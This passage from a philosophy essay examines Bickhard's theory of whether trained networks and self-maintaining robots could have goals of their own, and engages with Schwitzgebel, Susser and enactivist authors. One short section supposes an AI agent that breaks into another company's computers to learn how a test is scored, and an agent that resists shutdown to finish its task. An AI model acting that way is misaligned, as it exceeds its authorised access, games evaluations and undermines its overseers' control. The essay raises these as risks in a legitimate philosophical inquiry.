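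The fact that people chose a machine's loss function doesn't rule out its having functions of its own. Organisms didn't choose the conditions of natural selection, and a greyhound's legs are for running even though breeders selected them. If an external standard ruled out such functions, the etiological account would have to deny them to animals too.

Bickhard would repeat his argument about the lion without ancestors and say that a network that acquired the same weights by chance would behave identically, so training history can't be what makes a network's functions matter. Christensen and Bickhard add that the etiological account ignores what a failure does to the system that fails. If the flattery stops working, the model no longer has the effect its training selected for, but nothing need happen to the model as a result.

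They also doubt that selection can assign functions to parts with many effects. Testosterone triggers different genes in different cells, and if one of these effects disappeared, the body would probably still produce about as much testosterone. Neural networks raise a similar difficulty, because training adjusts the weights together and a single weight can affect many kinds of answer. An etiologist can therefore more safely assign a function to a whole pattern of behaviour, such as flattery, than to any one weight.

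The two sides are closer than this suggests. Christensen and Bickhard allow selection history some role in explaining what it means for a part to *have* a function, and object only to making it the basis of all function. On that view, a trained model could have functions that aren't borrowed and still have no stake in performing them. "Borrowed" describes a thermostat's function well, but it doesn't fit everything a trained network does.

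### Harmful goals without a stake

An agent can do harm in pursuing a goal whether or not the goal is its own in Bickhard's sense. For example, an AI agent taking a cybersecurity test might break into another company's computers to find out how the test is scored.

Showing that the agent's goal was borrowed would not make the company any safer. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, but they similarly warn that people who treat the models as mere statistical machines may overlook what they can do. Even an agent with no stake in existing may try to prevent a shutdown, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

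## What a machine would need to have goals of its own

An agent that avoids shutdown in order to finish a task keeps itself going because of the task. In a bacterium the dependence runs the other way, because finding sugar counts as a success only if it keeps the bacterium going. A machine with goals of its own, in Bickhard's sense, would have to be more like the bacterium. His conditions for this are spread over several papers, and together they come to four:

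1. The machine interacts with the world, so that what it does affects what it senses next. Without this loop it could never try something and find out how it went.
2. It anticipates how its interactions will go, and it can register that an anticipation has failed. Otherwise only an observer could tell that it was wrong, and it could not learn from the mistake.
3. It uses its anticipations to select what to do. An agent that can do many things has to avoid attempting those that its surroundings don't allow. As Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, points out, nobody can get a beer from the fridge in the middle of a forest.
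4. It goes on existing only if it selects well enough. Otherwise a failed anticipation is a fact about the machine but not a failure for it.

Interaction, detectable failure and selection are all features of a machine's control system, and engineers can already build robots with them. Bickhard thinks present robots still don't have goals of their own because their existence doesn't depend on selecting well.

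A neural network on its own doesn't even interact, as Bickhard argued in *Robots and Representations* (1998). A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs works as a sensor, except that training rather than design determines what it responds to. Inside a robot, the same network could help indicate which interactions are available. By this standard, a language-model agent that runs a command and reads the result does interact, though only with a computer.

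### Did Bickhard change his mind?

Bickhard was more hopeful about machines in his early papers than in his later remarks. *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* (1991) describes a machine that works much like the frog with its two scan results. The machine explores its surroundings and uses what it finds to select a strategy for pursuing its goal. If the strategy fails, it can detect that it was wrong about those surroundings. Bickhard considered such principles "in-principle easy to design and to build", though he expected interesting examples to be complex.

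By 1998 Bickhard thought that roboticists were already building robots with representations of their own. Moderately complex robots, he wrote, "naturally involve a form of representation that is representational for the robot". He cited designs by other researchers that led to the right kind of indications, whether or not anyone recognised them as representations. He argued that the designers had little choice, because in general a robot can choose well among actions only by anticipating their consequences. He also predicted that year that robotics would fulfil artificial intelligence's original ambition of creating genuine minds. Neither the 1991 paper nor *Robots and Representations* makes self-maintenance a condition.

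In 2015 he told Faggella, "I don't think computers could ever have normativity", and he thought that robots as people currently conceive them lacked it too. But he said that someone might one day build far-from-equilibrium machines. Such robots might have a stake in the world, he said, and there would then be a difference between succeeding and failing to indicate what they could do. This implies that the difference doesn't yet exist for robots, whereas in 1998 he had said that it did.

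By his own account, Bickhard introduced the thermodynamic basis of norms in his 1993 paper, so he already had the idea when he wrote about robots in 1998. It is therefore unlikely that he developed it between the earlier and later papers. The earlier papers probably explain how to organise a machine that represents, and leave aside what makes its errors count as errors. If so, most of the conflict disappears, because a robot can have the right organisation and still have nothing at stake.

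The 1998 paper still conflicts with the 2015 remarks. The paper attributes truth and falsity to the robot itself and doesn't address whether the robot has anything to lose, but the remarks deny them to robots that have nothing to lose. Bickhard seems to have kept his account of how representation works but changed his mind about existing robots. His "ever" about computers is consistent with his hopes for future machines if he meant computers made, like today's, of parts that last regardless of what the computer does.

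### A robot that looks for its charger

Suppose a cleaning robot goes to its charger whenever its battery runs low. Bickhard doesn't discuss this example, so the verdicts here come from applying his conditions to it.

In the simplest version, a fixed program steers the robot towards an infrared beacon on the charger. The robot interacts with the world, since each turn of its wheels changes what its sensor receives, but it anticipates nothing if it only follows the beacon. It can detect a failure if its program anticipates a charging current after docking and makes it back up and try again when none arrives. The robot also switches between cleaning and charging, but only because a low battery triggers the switch. To select as the frog does, it would have to compare expected outcomes, perhaps by choosing between a nearby charger that is often occupied and a distant one that is usually free.

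Whether this robot has a stake depends on whether one counts the body or the running process as the robot. The body has no stake, because a flat battery leaves it intact. The case is less clear for the process, because looking for the charger, unlike winning at chess, helps keep the process going. The process even switches activities to keep itself going, so it seems to be recursively self-maintenant.

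Bickhard's remark about batteries assumes that the robot is the body, but he gives no rule for deciding what counts as the robot. His doubt that every process forms a definite unit makes such a rule harder to supply. He asks whether there is any fact about what the units are in a field of crabgrass, which spreads by runners, some live and some decaying. If there isn't, there may also be no fact about what counts as the robot.

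Bickhard told Faggella that robots are too complicated to design from scratch and will have to learn to get around as infants do. In Faggella's paraphrase, robots can start to have a stake by maintaining what they have learned and what they have become through learning. So suppose that a second version of the robot learns its way around the house, chooses routes by what it expects to find, and gradually loses skills it doesn't use. It interacts, detects failures and selects. It can also lose something, because its skills will disappear if it misses the charger and lies idle for months.

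Whether a machine's fading skills meet Bickhard's requirements depends largely on how they fade. An engineer could write a line of code that weakens every unused skill by one per cent a day. But the chips would hold the smaller numbers as firmly as the larger ones, and the decay would stop if the engineer deleted the line. The code would only simulate a far-from-equilibrium process, as a program can simulate a flame. Skills stored as electric charges that leak away, and that only practice renews, would come closer to what Bickhard requires.

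Even real decay may not be enough. A footpath across a field disappears when people stop using it, and it helps keep itself open because it is easier to walk on than long grass. Few people would say that the path has anything at stake. Unlike the path, the robot can detect that things are going badly and do something else. That ability matters a great deal in Bickhard's theory, but his brief remark about learning doesn't establish that a robot could have a stake in its skills while its body needs no upkeep.

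In a third version, the robot's body wears out and the robot has to rebuild it. This version comes closest to meeting all four conditions, and at least one philosopher thinks engineers could build it with familiar tools.

### Is self-maintenance too easy to build?

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power. When it detects a fault in its left leg, it orders a new part, checks that it is compatible, releases the old one and installs the replacement. It has three processors, so it can eject a faulty one and run on the other two until a new one arrives. If the robot works somewhere acidic that corrodes its shell, it keeps recoating the shell with lacquer.

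Schwitzgebel is answering the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that AI systems can be conscious. One of Seth's reasons is that they lack *autopoiesis*, the continual regeneration of a system's own material and boundary. Schwitzgebel doesn't see why consciousness should require autopoiesis, but he also argues that a machine could be autopoietic. The robot relies on deliveries, but people also rely on food for vitamins their bodies can't make.

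Bickhard never ruled out machines with goals, so he could accept the robot in the example as one, even though the example concerns consciousness. The robot's own goals would include reaching the light and having a working left leg. Cleaning its owner's floor would not be one unless the owner sent spare parts only when the floor was clean. Cleaning would then help keep the robot in existence, but the robot would also have to select cleaning for that reason.

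Schwitzgebel suggests that even his desktop computer may be minimally autopoietic, because it draws power, repels viruses and sometimes gets him to install new parts. Bickhard can respond that the desktop, like the laptop, is similar to the flame. But if a machine can have functions of its own by doing so little, we learn very little about it from being told that it has them.

Bickhard faces a harder problem if engineers build two of these robots, one held together by bolts and the other by electromagnets. Both look for light in the same way. If the power fails, the magnetic robot falls apart, while the bolted one only stops. On Bickhard's test, the magnetic robot has more of a stake in finding light because it is flimsier. He can point out that this difference has effects, unlike the difference between Millikan's two lions. But the effects appear only when the power fails. Until then, the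 same internal processes guide both robots, and it is odd that bolts should make one robot's goals less its own.

Bickhard's best reply is that autonomy comes in degrees. The bolted robot still has to replace worn parts, so it has lost only some of its stake in maintaining itself. This reply doesn't cover a robot made entirely of parts that never wear out. By his test, that robot would have no goals of its own, however resourcefully it looked for light. Accepting his link between goals and self-maintenance means accepting this conclusion, so anyone who finds it unbelievable has a reason to reject the link.

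### What counts as a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human intelligence depends on having a human body, which shapes what we can reach, what we can see and what matters to us. If he was right, building a humanlike mind would mean copying the human body and raising the copy in human society. Susser thinks this isn't feasible and asks instead what an artificial intelligence unlike ours would need. It would still need a body, but Dreyfus describes bodies from the human point of view and doesn't say what a human body has in common with an octopus's.

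Susser takes the answer from Bickhard: both are recursively self-maintaining physical systems. By this test a bacterium has a body too.

Susser concludes that putting a digital model of a body inside a computer is no better than attaching a humanoid shell to one, because a body's skill in dealing with its surroundings is already intelligence. He advises engineers to start with simple systems that have a few skills and can adapt, and to let complexity grow from there. He also expects genuine artificial intelligence to be hard to tell apart from artificial life.

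Bickhard requires that a machine *need* its intelligence, and self-maintenance alone doesn't ensure that. A self-maintaining machine could find light with a routine as simple as a bacterium's while its sophisticated planner drew up contracts for its owner. The machine would have a stake only in finding light. To give it a stake in difficult work, its builders would have to make its existence depend on doing that work well. Engineers usually aim for the opposite, building machines whose parts last and whose data survive a power cut.

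### Must a machine make its own parts?

Bickhard's theory is often hard to distinguish from *enactivism*, the view that mind is grounded in the self-production of living things. Enactivism grew out of the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called this self-production autopoiesis. Both theories date from around 1970, and according to both, all living systems have some form of cognition. But Bickhard thinks enactivists start in the wrong place.

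Bickhard objects to a definition of an autonomous system as a network of processes that enable one another and would run down without the network. He argues that this definition focuses on relations within the system, whereas self-maintenance is a relation between a system and the outside conditions it needs to exist. He says self-maintenance has nothing directly to do with producing components.

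On Bickhard's account, Schwitzgebel's robot can order its legs from a factory and still count as self-maintaining, as long as it does enough to preserve the conditions for its own existence.

Bickhard also objects that autopoiesis is all-or-nothing, which leaves no room for a system to learn or adapt. Enactivists later added *adaptivity*, the ability to steer away from conditions that threaten the system's survival, but he considers this an ad hoc addition that the definition of autopoiesis doesn't support. In his own theory, a bacterium that switches activities to keep itself going is already adapting. He also disagrees with those enactivists who reject all internal representation. He thinks they have good arguments against codes, but that anticipations can be true or false without being codes.

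Bickhard's other objection is to how enactivists derive norms from the fact that life is *precarious*. He argues that this word already implies that something can go badly, so it can't explain how norms arise. He explains precariousness by thermodynamics instead, but his objection partly applies to his own account, because his word "stake" has a similar implication that thermodynamics doesn't support either.

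In *The Problem of Meaning*, the enactivists Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) want to build artificial agents that are the source of their own values and goals, which they think requires both autonomy and adaptivity. Because engineers have struggled to make robots that physically produce themselves, Kiverstein and his colleagues favour robots with self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving. The charging robot with fading skills is a simple example. They think such patterns provide a basis for norms in much the same way as metabolism does. Bickhard does not clearly commit himself to a view this permissive.

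Kiverstein and colleagues hope to model these robots with the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes organisms as keeping themselves in expected states by minimising a quantity called free energy. Because the framework also fits swinging pendulums, Kiverstein and colleagues look for agents only among systems that select actions according to the free energy they expect those actions to produce. In one simulation, an artificial bacterium learned in this way to follow a chemical gradient.

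Critics reply that a system which returns to a steady state keeps no trace of its history, whereas an organism's past shapes what it does next. They also argue that the mathematics assumes a symmetry between system and surroundings that agents lack. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that systems which never quite settle could retain their history, though they knew of no formal models that showed this for agents. Even a successful model would leave Bickhard's main question open, because the program that simulates the bacterium doesn't need sugar, even though the simulated bacterium selects actions by what it anticipates.

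In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that no algorithm can be a genuine agent. An organism faces a world full of ambiguous cues and has to work out what is relevant before it can apply any rule. An algorithm, they argue, works in a small world of well-defined terms and can solve only problems that its rules contain "explicitly or implicitly". They argue that the ability to find what is relevant comes from the way living things manufacture themselves, and they conclude that machines can only mimic this ability.

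The word "implicitly" makes this claim hard to test. Whenever a program copes with a problem its designers never imagined, one can say that the problem was implicit in its rules, just as one could say that the problems a bacterium copes with are implicit in its chemistry.

Jaeger and colleagues also define machines as physical implementations of algorithms. Schwitzgebel's robot runs algorithms, but it also physically corrodes and replaces its own legs, which no calculation can do. If their argument succeeds, it shows that running the right program isn't enough for agency, and Bickhard agrees with that. But an artefact that really manufactured itself would fall outside their definition of a machine, so their argument gives no reason to think nobody could build one.
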